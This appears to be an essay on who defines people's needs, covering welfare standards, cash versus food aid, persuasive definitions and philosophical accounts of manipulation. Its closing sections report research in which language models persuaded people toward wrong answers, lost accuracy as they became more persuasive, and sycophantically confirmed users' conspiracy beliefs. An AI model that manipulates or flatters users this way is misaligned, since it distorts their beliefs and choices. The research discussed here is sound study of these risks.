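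In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), the Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus argued that the state in Soviet-type societies had almost completely taken over the definition of needs. Officials decided what to produce, and so determined which needs people could satisfy and even which they could voice. Shoppers couldn't correct the planners by buying something else, and voters couldn't remove them. Whatever people received came as a gift from a state that claimed to know their interests. On this account, better statistics wouldn't have cured the shortages, because the officials' underlying aim was to extend their own control over the country's resources.

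The party behaved like the tribunal that Marcuse had ruled out. It made bad mistakes and, worse, people had no way to make it notice them. If an English council wrongly turns Edith down, she can complain, go to court, tell a newspaper or vote against the councillors. If she has enough money, she can also hire somebody. These options give officials some reason to revise the council's definition of need, though they don't make that definition right.

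### How a need becomes political

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser studied the arguments about needs that take place before anyone applies for help. Silva (2017), in *Esboçando uma teoria crítica da necessidade*, divides her account into three struggles, which can happen at the same time. People fight over whether a need is a public matter, what exactly it is a need for, and whether anyone will provide it.

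The dispute over what would meet a need is the easiest to overlook. Almost everybody agrees that homeless people need shelter, but they agree much less about whether that means a bed for the night or a permanent home, which may in turn require a rent subsidy, a job or childcare. Each answer costs different people money. A politician can therefore support "meeting the need for shelter" and still oppose almost everything homeless people ask for.

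One of Fraser's cases is violence against wives, which most Americans long treated as a private family matter. Feminists named it wife battering and argued that it was a political problem, because women without money, housing or childcare couldn't leave. Activists opened shelters and often ran them with women who had been beaten themselves. When local governments began to pay for the shelters, professional social workers took over much of the work. They wrote case histories and treated the residents as clients with low self-esteem. Counselling fitted this view of the problem more easily than the demand for an independent income did.

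Fraser thinks experts often translate a movement's demand into something an agency can administer, and in doing so turn a group with a shared grievance into a series of individual cases. She recognizes that public money for shelters was a real gain, and a woman escaping a violent husband needs a bed, whoever runs the shelter. But if caseworkers describe her need as low self-esteem, they may build up her confidence and then discharge her without anywhere to live.

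Fraser (1989), in *The Struggle over Needs*, argues that some interpretations of people's needs are better than others, and proposes two tests for judging them. The procedural test favours interpretations that people reach through inclusive discussion among equals. The test of consequences favours interpretations that don't put some groups at a disadvantage compared with others. When the tests conflict, people have to balance democracy against equality. Fraser rejects two other ways of identifying the best interpretation: matching it to the need "as it really is", and finding a group whose position in society guarantees that it sees clearly.

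These are good reasons to trust one interpretation more than another, but they can't be all that makes it correct. In a village where radon, an odourless radioactive gas, seeps into every house, everyone could take part in a fair meeting and agree that the houses need no work. The gas harms rich and poor alike, so no group loses out to another. Fraser could say that a good discussion would include somebody with a radon detector. It should, but the detector improves the discussion by making it more likely to discover a danger that already existed.

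Fraser's tests are more persuasive about who should decide, and so is her proposal to turn justified claims of need into social rights. A right would let Edith insist on help instead of depending on an official's kindness. Officials would still have to define who holds the right, so the dispute over how to interpret needs would continue when they write the regulations.

Lawrence Hamilton, a South African political theorist, wants permanent institutions for debating needs. In *The Political Philosophy of Needs* (2003), he holds that institutions shape both people's needs and their awareness of them, so neither a survey of wants nor an expert's list is enough. Citizens and the state, he argues, should regularly evaluate both the needs and the institutions that produce them. In *Freedom Is Power* (2014), he proposes local assemblies where people can voice their needs and pass them on to the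 national legislature, special representation for the least powerful groups, and a regular chance to revise the constitution.

An assembly like that could have kept housing and childcare on the agenda after the social workers arrived. It would be less useful to people who can't attend. Edith, who finds it hard to leave the house, would need somebody to visit her, and that visitor would then interpret her needs.

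### Letting the public write the list

Since 2008, British researchers have asked ordinary people to work out what a household needs. The result is the Minimum Income Standard, which the Centre for Research in Social Policy at Loughborough University produces. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures and describes the method:

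1. Researchers recruit groups of about six to eight people from mixed social backgrounds. Everyone in a group belongs to the type of household under discussion, so pensioners decide about pensioners.
2. The group discusses an imaginary person, not its own members. The minimum has to cover more than food, clothes and shelter, and allow people to take part in society.
3. Members walk through the person's home in their imagination and list what it should contain, how good each thing should be, how long it should last and where to buy it. Then they turn to needs outside the home.
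4. Experts check a few parts of the list. A nutritionist turns the group's example meals into a week's menu and suggests healthier changes, and specialists calculate fuel use and advise on motoring.
5. New groups check and amend the list, including the nutritionist's suggestions, and try to settle whatever earlier groups couldn't agree on.
6. The researchers price everything and work out how much a household must earn to afford it.

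Groups write the lists from scratch every four years, most recently in 2024, and review them halfway through. In the other years the researchers just adjust for inflation. For the 2026 review, 13 groups met between October 2025 and February 2026. They needed a clear reason and a consensus to change anything. The results for three kinds of household were these:

| Household | Yearly earnings needed | Share of the minimum that out-of-work benefits provide, after housing costs |
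|---|---|---|
| Single adult of working age | £31,500 | 24% |
| Lone parent with two children | £67,600 | 36% |
| Couple with two children | £77,400 between them | 28% |

A single adult working full time on the legal minimum wage reaches 73 per cent of the standard. Nation.Cymru's *4m UK households in work not earning enough for decent life* (2026) reports that an estimated 4.2 million working households fell below the standard in the year before Labour took office in 2024.

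The discussions can bring out things a committee of experts might not know. In Bristol, a man suggested that hair braiding was a luxury. A woman with children of mixed heritage told him that her children needed it, though they could do without extensions. He wasn't being unreasonable, but he didn't know much about that kind of hair. The budget still covers braiding. Fraser's procedural test is meant to reward exchanges like this.

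The groups also include things that many people would call wants. In 2026, they added a streaming subscription at £5.99 a month to the budget for working-age adults without children, so the budgets for all household types now include one. Some participants said they could manage with free programmes. Others said that friends and relatives talk about what they watch, and one woman had felt left out because she didn't know what *Stranger Things* was. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the standard covers "needs, not wants". That is defensible if a decent life includes being able to join in, as it does in the definition the groups start from. Someone who limits needs to health and survival will think the groups have proved Minogue's point.

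The biggest change in 2026 was in housing. Groups had always assumed that families and pensioners would rent from a council or housing association. They still thought such housing was good enough, but they no longer believed that people could get it in a reasonable time. One lone parent with a disabled son had heard that the wait would be at least eight years. The budgets therefore now assume a private landlord, which adds about £7,800 to what a lone parent with two children has to earn. As Colton would, the groups asked what would actually happen to the family, not what a better-run country could offer it. Groups have also added £200 a year for health care because of long waits for the National Health Service. Loughborough University's *Difficulty accessing socially rented homes means some families need close to £8,000* says the foundation sees growing doubt that people can count on the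 state. The list of needs is getting longer here because the government provides less, whereas Minogue expected needs to grow as governments took on more.

Experts keep more influence than the nutritionist's menu suggests. Researchers choose the questions, run the discussions and calculate the rents. They also assume that everyone is in fairly good health, so the standard doesn't cover the extra costs of Edith's arthritis. Participants don't have to pay for what they agree on, and in a small group they may agree partly out of politeness. Even so, the method gives the public a good deal of control over what a minimum includes, and readers can see the reason for each item.

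The UK government decides how much it pays in benefits. In April 2026, the basic rate of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, rose to about £98 a week for a single person over 25. *Universal credit is set to rise*, an opinion article in Big Issue, points out that nobody based that figure on an assessment of what people need.

### Cash or a box of food

Agencies that help poor people can avoid much of this argument by giving them money and letting each household decide how to spend it. Many give food or other goods instead, often because they expect people to spend cash badly. Researchers can test that expectation by giving some people cash and others goods of the same value.

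Cunha (2014), in *Testing Paternalism*, compared food aid with cash in a Mexican government programme for poor rural households. Villages were randomly assigned to receive packages of ten foods, cash, or neither. J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico* reports a sample of 208 villages, followed from 2003 to 2005. An earlier version of *Testing Paternalism* reports that households given cash did not spend it on vices, and that there was little evidence that the packages led people to eat more food overall than the cash did.

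The packages made little difference to the total because most families already bought more food than a package contained. If a family spends 1,000 pesos a month on food and gets a box worth 200 containing things it would have bought anyway, it has 200 pesos more to spend as it likes, just as if it had been given cash. The box changes what the family eats only if it contains more of a food than the family would have bought. Cunha found that this effect varied a lot between the ten foods. The small differences in what women and children ate under the two schemes had no meaningful effect on their health.

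The trial is therefore evidence against the view that these families needed planners to choose their food, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a box were large enough to force a real change in diet. The food packages did have one advantage unrelated to anyone's judgment. Both kinds of aid increased the demand for food, but only the packages brought more of it into the villages. J-PAL reports that prices were lower as a result, which helps neighbours who buy food but hurts farmers who sell it.

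Other evidence also does not support the fear that people will spend cash aid on vices. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (2017), by David Evans and Anna Popova, combined 19 studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia and found that people who received cash spent slightly less on alcohol and tobacco, on average. People may under-report such spending, but that would explain the result only if they under-reported it more after receiving cash.

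### What people do with a choice

Home care offers a more direct test of letting recipients decide. In Arkansas, researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 disabled and older adults to either the usual agency care or a monthly allowance they could spend on care themselves, for example by hiring a relative. *Improving the Quality of Medicaid Personal Assistance through Consumer Direction* (Leslie Foster and colleagues, 2003) found that those with the allowance were much more satisfied and reported fewer unmet needs, and that their health and safety were no worse.

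In 2008, Caroline Glendinning and colleagues evaluated an English trial of individual budgets for social care and found more mixed results. People with mental health problems and younger people with physical disabilities tended to benefit. Older people with budgets reported lower psychological wellbeing than those with conventional services, and many of them found planning and managing their own care a burden. Edith might be delighted to hire her niece, or she might dread the paperwork. An agency that respects her judgment about her needs should let her say she would rather somebody else arranged her care.

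Poor people don't always want cash, either. Kalle Hirvonen and John Hoddinott (2021), in *Beneficiary Views on Cash and In-Kind Payments*, studied a large Ethiopian programme that paid most people in cash. No more than 17 per cent in any year said they wanted only cash, and most wanted at least part of the payment in food. Their preference for food grew when food prices rose, which makes sense, because a sack of grain feeds a family for just as long when grain is expensive. An economist who assumes that cash suits them best is also making a claim about what other people want.

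### Who chooses what counts as success

Cash and goods do well on different measures. In *The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers* (2018), Hoddinott, Susanna Sandström and Joanna Upton compared the two in Niger. Households that received food ate more and had better diets, even after the harvest. Households that received cash spent more on repairing their homes and on farming. Delivering the food cost 15 per cent more. Which is better depends on whether the aim is to improve diets this season or to let a family deal with a problem it thinks is more urgent, such as its roof, and we can't determine from the trial which aim is right.

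In northern Ecuador, Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues (2014) compared food, cash and vouchers that people could spend only on approved foods. Food increased calorie intake most, while vouchers increased dietary variety most and cost less than food. Ugo Gentilini's *Revisiting the "Cash versus Food" Debate* (2016) reviewed comparisons from ten countries and found that no form of aid was the most effective overall, though cash and vouchers usually cost less to deliver. The results depended on the place, the objective and how researchers measured it.

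The size of the payment also matters. Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash grants that cost the same, about $124 per household. Neither improved the main measures of children's health within a year, but the cash did more for household consumption. Grants costing $517 brought modest improvements in children's diets and growth. A 2024 review by Tommaso Crosta and colleagues pooled 115 studies of unconditional cash programmes and found average gains in consumption, income, food security and several other outcomes. Most of those studies compared cash with no aid, so they do not show whether cash helps people more than a service would.

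Services have the clearest advantage over cash grants where a family can't buy what it needs, such as a village water system, or a doctor in a place that has none. Grants and services can also work together. Michael Walker and colleagues (2025) found that infant deaths fell by nearly half among poor households in rural Kenya that received grants of about $1,000, and that the gains were largest for families who lived near a clinic with a doctor.

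In nearly all these trials, researchers and funders chose the outcomes. They measured calories and beer consumption because donors worry about hunger and drinking. Few asked recipients beforehand which outcomes mattered most to them. The research organization IDinsight did something close to this in 2019 for GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. It asked nearly 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana how they would trade higher incomes against saving lives. Respondents put more weight on saving lives, especially young children's, than GiveWell's staff had, and some chose saving lives however much cash the interviewers set against it. Someone who took their answers seriously might well spend less on cash grants and more on preventing malaria.

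## Persuasion that changes what a person wants

IDinsight's interviewers asked people what mattered to them. Someone who is confident about what another person needs can also try to change what that person wants. Suppose the man with the worn hip has been refusing the operation, and the surgeon shows him a film of an old man who can no longer get out of his chair. The patient now asks for the operation and signs the consent form sincerely. The surgeon hasn't overridden him, but whether he decided for himself depends on how she changed his mind.

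### Calling a need "real"

Sometimes the word "need" is enough to change what a person wants. A surgeon might tell a patient, "You want to keep out of hospital, but what you really need is a new hip." This sounds like a description of the patient's condition, but it is also a recommendation.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1938), in *Definicje perswazyjne* (the Polish translation of his essay *Persuasive Definitions*), studied definitions that give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keep its emotional force, and so redirect people's approval or disapproval. He imagines a community in which "cultured" at first means well read and familiar with the arts, and in time becomes a compliment. Then someone who cares more about imagination announces that the *real* meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. This person is trying to get people to admire imagination as they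 have admired book learning, not reporting a discovery about the word.

Stevenson thought that the words "real" and "true" are often signs of such definitions. People generally accept what they take to be true, so calling a meaning the true one is a way of urging them to accept it. He quotes a character in an Aldous Huxley novel who mocks brewers for praising "true" temperance, which allows a bottle of wine with every meal and three large whiskies after dinner.

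According to the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, a persuasive definition works when a word has strong emotional associations and a vague descriptive meaning, and listeners don't notice that the meaning has changed while the associations have stayed. The word "need" has both the associations and the vagueness. If Daniel tells Ruth that a real need is something she would still pay for in her worst month, he has ruled out the theatre and perhaps the vet, but he has given her no reason to think she would be just as well off without them. Marcuse did something similar for a whole society when he divided needs into true and false.

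Stevenson didn't think that persuasive definitions were always bad, or that choosing between them was arbitrary. Some nineteenth-century critics used a narrow definition of "poet" to say that Alexander Pope was not one. To decide whether to agree, readers had to ask whether they shared the critics' low opinion of Pope, and for that they had to know his work. Similarly, Ruth can't look up in a dictionary whether the vet's bill was a real need, but she can think about what losing the dog would have done to her.

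Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, suggests that such a definition is legitimate if the speaker makes clear what theory it rests on and justifies the new meaning, so that listeners can see what they are being invited to accept. One of Aberdein's examples is Gandhi's remark that a victory is only a victory if the defeated side doesn't hate the victor. Nobody is likely to be misled by it, and anyone can see roughly how he would argue for it. Bradshaw's definition of "real need" also passes this test, since he stated it openly. Daniel's would pass if he told Ruth that he was counting only what keeps her housed because she was about to lose the flat.

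People who keep to a word's customary meaning can also be persuading. CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a reference article from the French national research organization, makes this point about Stevenson's dialogue between two people who disagree over whether a friend is cultured. One uses the traditional definition to exclude the friend and the other uses a new one to include him, yet Stevenson accuses only the second speaker of persuasion. An official who insists that only food and shelter count as needs is also directing where money goes, even if that definition is traditional.

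People can talk about what someone really needs without redefining anything. If a mechanic tells a driver that she doesn't really need a new battery because the contacts are dirty, he is correcting a mistake about what will start the car. One can distinguish a correction from a redefinition by dropping the word "need" and saying what will happen with the thing and without it. The mechanic could still make his whole point this way, but the surgeon would have to admit that part of her remark was her own opinion about what is worth the risk.

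### What makes influence manipulative

The surgeon's film contains no definitions, but many people would still ask whether she was manipulating her patient. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. On their account, a persuader openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the other person. Coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable option, but the victim still understands the situation and decides to give in. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, or undermines assumptions they can usually rely on. The concealment must be intentional. Manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses.

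Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. For Noggle, manipulating someone means moving a lever away from the setting the influencer believes is ideal. On this view, a quack who sincerely believes in his pills isn't manipulating the patients he frightens into buying them. Anne Barnhill accepts most of this account but would judge the quack by his patients' actual interests.

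*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, whether or not it is hidden. On this view, subliminal advertising is near one end of the scale, and a friend's cheerful tone of voice hardly counts as manipulation. Applying the definition requires somebody to judge how much reflection is sufficient.

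Susser and his co-authors use two stories about martinis to argue against Noggle. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of a martini lover who ought not to drink. They encourage a desire she has little reason to satisfy, but Susser and his co-authors don't call this manipulation, because she can see what her friends are doing and decide for herself. In the second, her friends know she is worried about her weight and share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to come across them. She decides not to drink, and even agrees that this is the better decision. Susser and his co-authors say her friends manipulated her, because she didn't know they were steering her.

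Susser and his co-authors seem right that people can be manipulated into good decisions. Their claim that manipulation always has to be hidden is harder to accept. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. She knows what he is trying to do. Susser and his co-authors have to say that he either coerces her or merely gives her a bad reason to drink, and neither description fits very well.

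### A warning, a compliment and a friend

The three accounts give different verdicts on some ordinary attempts to change what people want:

| Attempt | Hidden influence | Moving a lever from its ideal setting | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette packet carries an accurate photograph of diseased lungs | No | No, if the fear fits the danger | To some extent |
| A salesperson tells a customer that a coat was made for him | Only if he thinks she means it | Yes, if she thinks it doesn't suit him | Yes, mildly |
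| A friend mentions only the facts on one side | Yes | Yes, if the overall picture is misleading | Hard to say |

Susser and his co-authors don't think the photograph is manipulative, because smokers can easily tell that the health authorities want them to quit and are using fear and disgust to help them do it. They would call the photograph manipulative if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to use it so that smokers would take up drinking.

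Noggle thinks it matters whether the fear is proportionate to the danger. Smoking kills up to half of the people who never quit, so a picture of diseased lungs hardly exaggerates the risk. Other warnings can be accurate and still cause too much fear. Sunstein imagines officials telling people that they will triple their risk of dying from heart disease if they neglect some precaution, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. That warning will frighten many people who would not worry if they saw the actual numbers.

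Sunstein regards describing the risk as tripled as mildly manipulative, and he says graphic warnings are aimed more at quick, automatic reactions than at careful thought. He doesn't conclude that governments should avoid these warnings, since they might save many lives. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to his critics, he separates the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it may be justified, so he can call a warning somewhat manipulative without opposing it.

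The customer in the shop knows that the salesperson is paid to sell coats. Sunstein thinks such knowledge makes manipulation less objectionable, since everyone understands what advertisers and sellers are trying to do. Susser and his co-authors would go further and say that if the customer sees through her compliment, he can allow for it like any other fact, so she isn't manipulating him at all. But people are not very good at allowing for flattery, even when they see through it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave participants a leaflet in which a shop complimented them on their sense of style. The participants recognized that the shop had an ulterior motive and corrected their stated opinions of it, but their automatic reactions remained more favourable.

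The friend's case is harder for Sunstein to explain. Suppose a friend wants Ruth to move to a cheaper flat. The friend mentions the damp, the noise and the rent in Ruth's present flat, but leaves out that the new landlord doesn't allow dogs. Ruth thinks it over carefully, so she doesn't lack reflection. Sunstein also says that a persuader must present facts in a sufficiently fair and neutral way, and the friend plainly doesn't. But then the fault is in the friend's selection of facts, and more reflection on the same facts wouldn't have helped Ruth.

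The hidden-influence account explains this case best. Ruth assumed that her friend would have mentioned the dog, as people usually can with friends. She might not have assumed the same of a letting agent. Noggle can criticize the friend for giving Ruth a misleading picture, but not if the missing fact made no difference to which flat was better for her. Ruth might object even then, because she would probably want to know that her friend had been deciding what she should hear.

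None of these definitions seems to cover everything that can go wrong when one person changes what another wants. Sunstein offers a practical test that can be used with any of them: whether the person would justifiably feel betrayed on finding out. The friend could ask herself how Ruth would react to hearing the whole story. This is a good question for most conversations between friends, but it is less reliable when the influence is strong enough to change what Ruth cares about, because then she may no longer mind.

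### Being glad afterwards

Gerald Dworkin suggested in his 1972 essay *Paternalism* that parents who restrict their children are making a kind of wager that the children will later see the point of the restrictions and welcome them, even if they do not now. Christman (2014), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, explains soft paternalism towards adults in a similar way. The helper believes that something is temporarily impairing the person's judgment, and that the person would consent to the interference once the impairment had passed.

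Successful influence can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines two people of sound mind with different religious beliefs. Some psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes, and afterwards both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not use this process. Each would end up happy with a faith the other was happy to have lost, so their later approval can't show which faith either needed.

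Experiments have produced a similar effect on a small scale. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many participants didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen that face. When they later saw the same pair again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally turned down. They came to prefer it because they believed they already did, though little depends on a preference between two strangers' faces, and people presumably hold on to their religion more firmly.

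Some choices change people without any trickery. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people who have never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and that becoming a parent may also change what they care about. Their present preferences are therefore a poor guide to the choice. In *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019), Paul and Sunstein apply this problem to Sunstein and Thaler's standard that nudges should make people better off by their own judgment.

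Imagine a couple who can't decide whether to have a child. If their relatives talk them into it, they will very likely be glad, because they will love the child, but they may be just as glad of their freedom if their relatives talk them out of it. Either intervention would make them better off as judged by themselves, so the relatives can't use that standard to decide what to say. They can't rely on the couple's present wishes either, because those aren't settled.

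It therefore helps to ask whether the person would also have been glad if the opposite had happened. A woman who recovers from severe depression may be grateful to the friends who pestered her into seeing a doctor. She would hardly have been grateful if they had left her ill, so her gratitude is some evidence that they were right. Rawls's converts would have been content either way, so their contentment is no evidence that converting them was right.

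This comparison can still go wrong if the influence has destroyed the person's ability to object. In the 1940s, surgeons performed lobotomies that left some agitated patients calm and uncomplaining. Such a patient might seem content after the operation and would have remained miserable without it. To see what was wrong, we have to consider what the operation took away as well as whether the patient approved of the result.

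Christman would look at the history of a person's values. On his view, people are autonomous if they can reflect on how they came to be as they are and accept it without feeling deeply alienated from themselves. One of Rawls's converts might be horrified to learn about the psychological process that changed him, but if it had been thorough enough, he might regard it as a blessing. The test is therefore better at detecting clumsy influence than thorough influence.

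Christman gives a good reason to doubt that helpers should respond to all this by keeping their influence to a minimum. In his example, Irina has just escaped from forced prostitution in a foreign country, and there are signs that she may go back to the brothel. An aid worker would usually find out whether Irina is capable of deciding for herself and, if she is, leave the decision to her. But the worker's behaviour affects whether Irina is capable. Someone in her position may need other people to take her judgment seriously before she can trust it herself. If the worker is dismissive, Irina may lose what confidence she has, and the worker will have helped to create the incapacity that then seems to permit deciding for her.

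Leaving Irina alone could have the same result. Christman thinks the worker should talk with her about what she values and what sort of life she could accept as her own. This will probably change what she wants, but almost anything else the worker could do, including doing nothing, would change it too.

### Safeguards

Since helpers can't avoid influencing people, they need ways to keep the influence honest. The most obvious way is to disclose their method and any stake they have in the outcome. The surgeon could tell the man that she is showing him the film because she thinks he underestimates how bad his hip will get, and that the hospital earns money from each operation. He would then know how she is trying to influence him, though her influence might be just as strong.

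In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form, with a default answer, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand. They told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced both groups. This suggests that the default didn't depend on deceiving anyone, which may be reassuring, but also that telling people about an influence doesn't free them from it.

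Disclosing a financial interest can even make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) where people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. It is therefore better, where possible, for the surgeon to have no financial interest than to disclose one.

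A stronger safeguard is for people to endorse the influence while their judgment is unaffected by it, most clearly by agreeing in advance. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife that he is trying hard to quit, and that she may use any technique she can think of, including manipulation. She would then be acting on his instructions, as Odysseus's sailors acted on their captain's. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes consent to such help without saying so, but he thinks it may be better to ask when there is a real risk of misreading them.

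Without advance consent, the surgeon can still look for an endorsement that doesn't depend on her film. She could wait a fortnight for its effect to fade, have the man talk to one former patient who is delighted with her new hip and another who regrets the operation, and then ask him again. This works for a film but wouldn't work for an upbringing, because there is no earlier adult self to consult and the effect doesn't wear off in a fortnight.

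An easy way back limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. Someone who has been talked into a streaming subscription can cancel it, but the man can't get his old hip back, so the surgeon has more reason to check that he would want the operation even if he hadn't seen the film. The way back also has to be as easy in practice as it looks. Susser and his co-authors mention that Uber used to line up drivers' next rides automatically, and that drivers could turn this off, but it came back on after every break. And a way back doesn't help someone who has been persuaded not to take it, such as a cult member who is free to leave but has been convinced to stay.

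### How persuasive are conversations?

Conversation can change firmly held beliefs, sometimes for the better. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They report that belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still down two months later. The model mostly gave people evidence against their particular claims, which almost anyone would call persuasion.

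The same ability can persuade people of false claims. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had paid humans and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to persuade quiz takers towards either right or wrong answers. The quiz takers followed the model's advice more often in both cases. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference compared with training or instructing a model to be persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The people they persuaded were reflecting on reasons, as Sunstein would wish, but many of those reasons were false.

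These experiments measured beliefs and political opinions, usually after a single conversation, and they used models less capable than today's. They provide much less evidence about what happens to the wants of people who consult an assistant about their own lives for months.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to that question. They studied 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models screen and rate the conversations. When they checked the models against human judgments on a separate set, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale from none to severe.

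The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes. For example, they counted a conversation as severe if the user systematically handed moral judgments over to the assistant, whether or not those judgments suited the user.

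Of the three kinds of severe potential, the potential for false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm less often. About 48 conversations in 100,000 showed that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 18 showed that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret an assistant's advice don't always go back and tell it.

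In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the assistant's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed users' beliefs that people were conspiring against them. Users often sought this confirmation and built on it. Susser and his co-authors would struggle to call this manipulation, because it can happen without anyone intending to hide anything, but it can still change what a person believes and wants.

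In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may be glad to hand over a decision. Even so, the ratings are a real-life example of the problem with later consent. A company that trains an assistant on immediate approval could reward it for influence that users will regret, or for influence so effective that they never regret it. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

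### Who may define a user's good?

Writers on AI assistants mostly agree that users should decide what they really need, but they disagree about what the assistant should do as a result. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them, even with good intentions.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would hold assistants, or the companies behind them, to the duties of a lawyer or doctor. They would have to act in the user's best interests and disclose conflicts, so an assistant whose owner took money from payday lenders would have to tell Ruth this when she asked about loans. Erickson wants the assistant to be an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn someone about vaping and still answer the question. These duties put the assistant on the user's side, but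 they don't define the user's best interests, which Erickson says can depend on culture and context. English judges have the same difficulty deciding what a person's best interests are under the Mental Capacity Act.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Situating Vulnerability* that if a system gives extra protection to users it has labelled vulnerable, the label can justify overriding their own account of what they need. They want assistants to respond to the user's situation instead. For example, if a recently widowed man starts to treat the assistant as his only company, the assistant should notice and adjust, without permanently labelling him "bereaved" or "elderly". They make a partial exception for children, whose age alone is a reason for more caution.

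Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at several AI companies, argue in *Positive Alignment* that assistants should help people flourish, not merely avoid harming them. They recognize that this could become paternalistic, especially if an assistant pushed its own hidden values, so they propose that users authorize the guidance. One user might ask for help keeping to a long-term goal, while another might prefer an assistant that just follows instructions.

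This is the same kind of case as Sunstein's alcoholic and his wife, and it is a good answer when the person had the goal before the assistant influenced him. Suppose a man asks his assistant to stop him from messaging his former girlfriend late at night. When he asks it at midnight to draft a message, it can remind him of what he wanted that morning. But if he decided to cut her off only after the assistant had spent weeks telling him that she was toxic, his request doesn't show that the guidance serves a goal of his own. He would do better to talk to somebody who knows both him and her.
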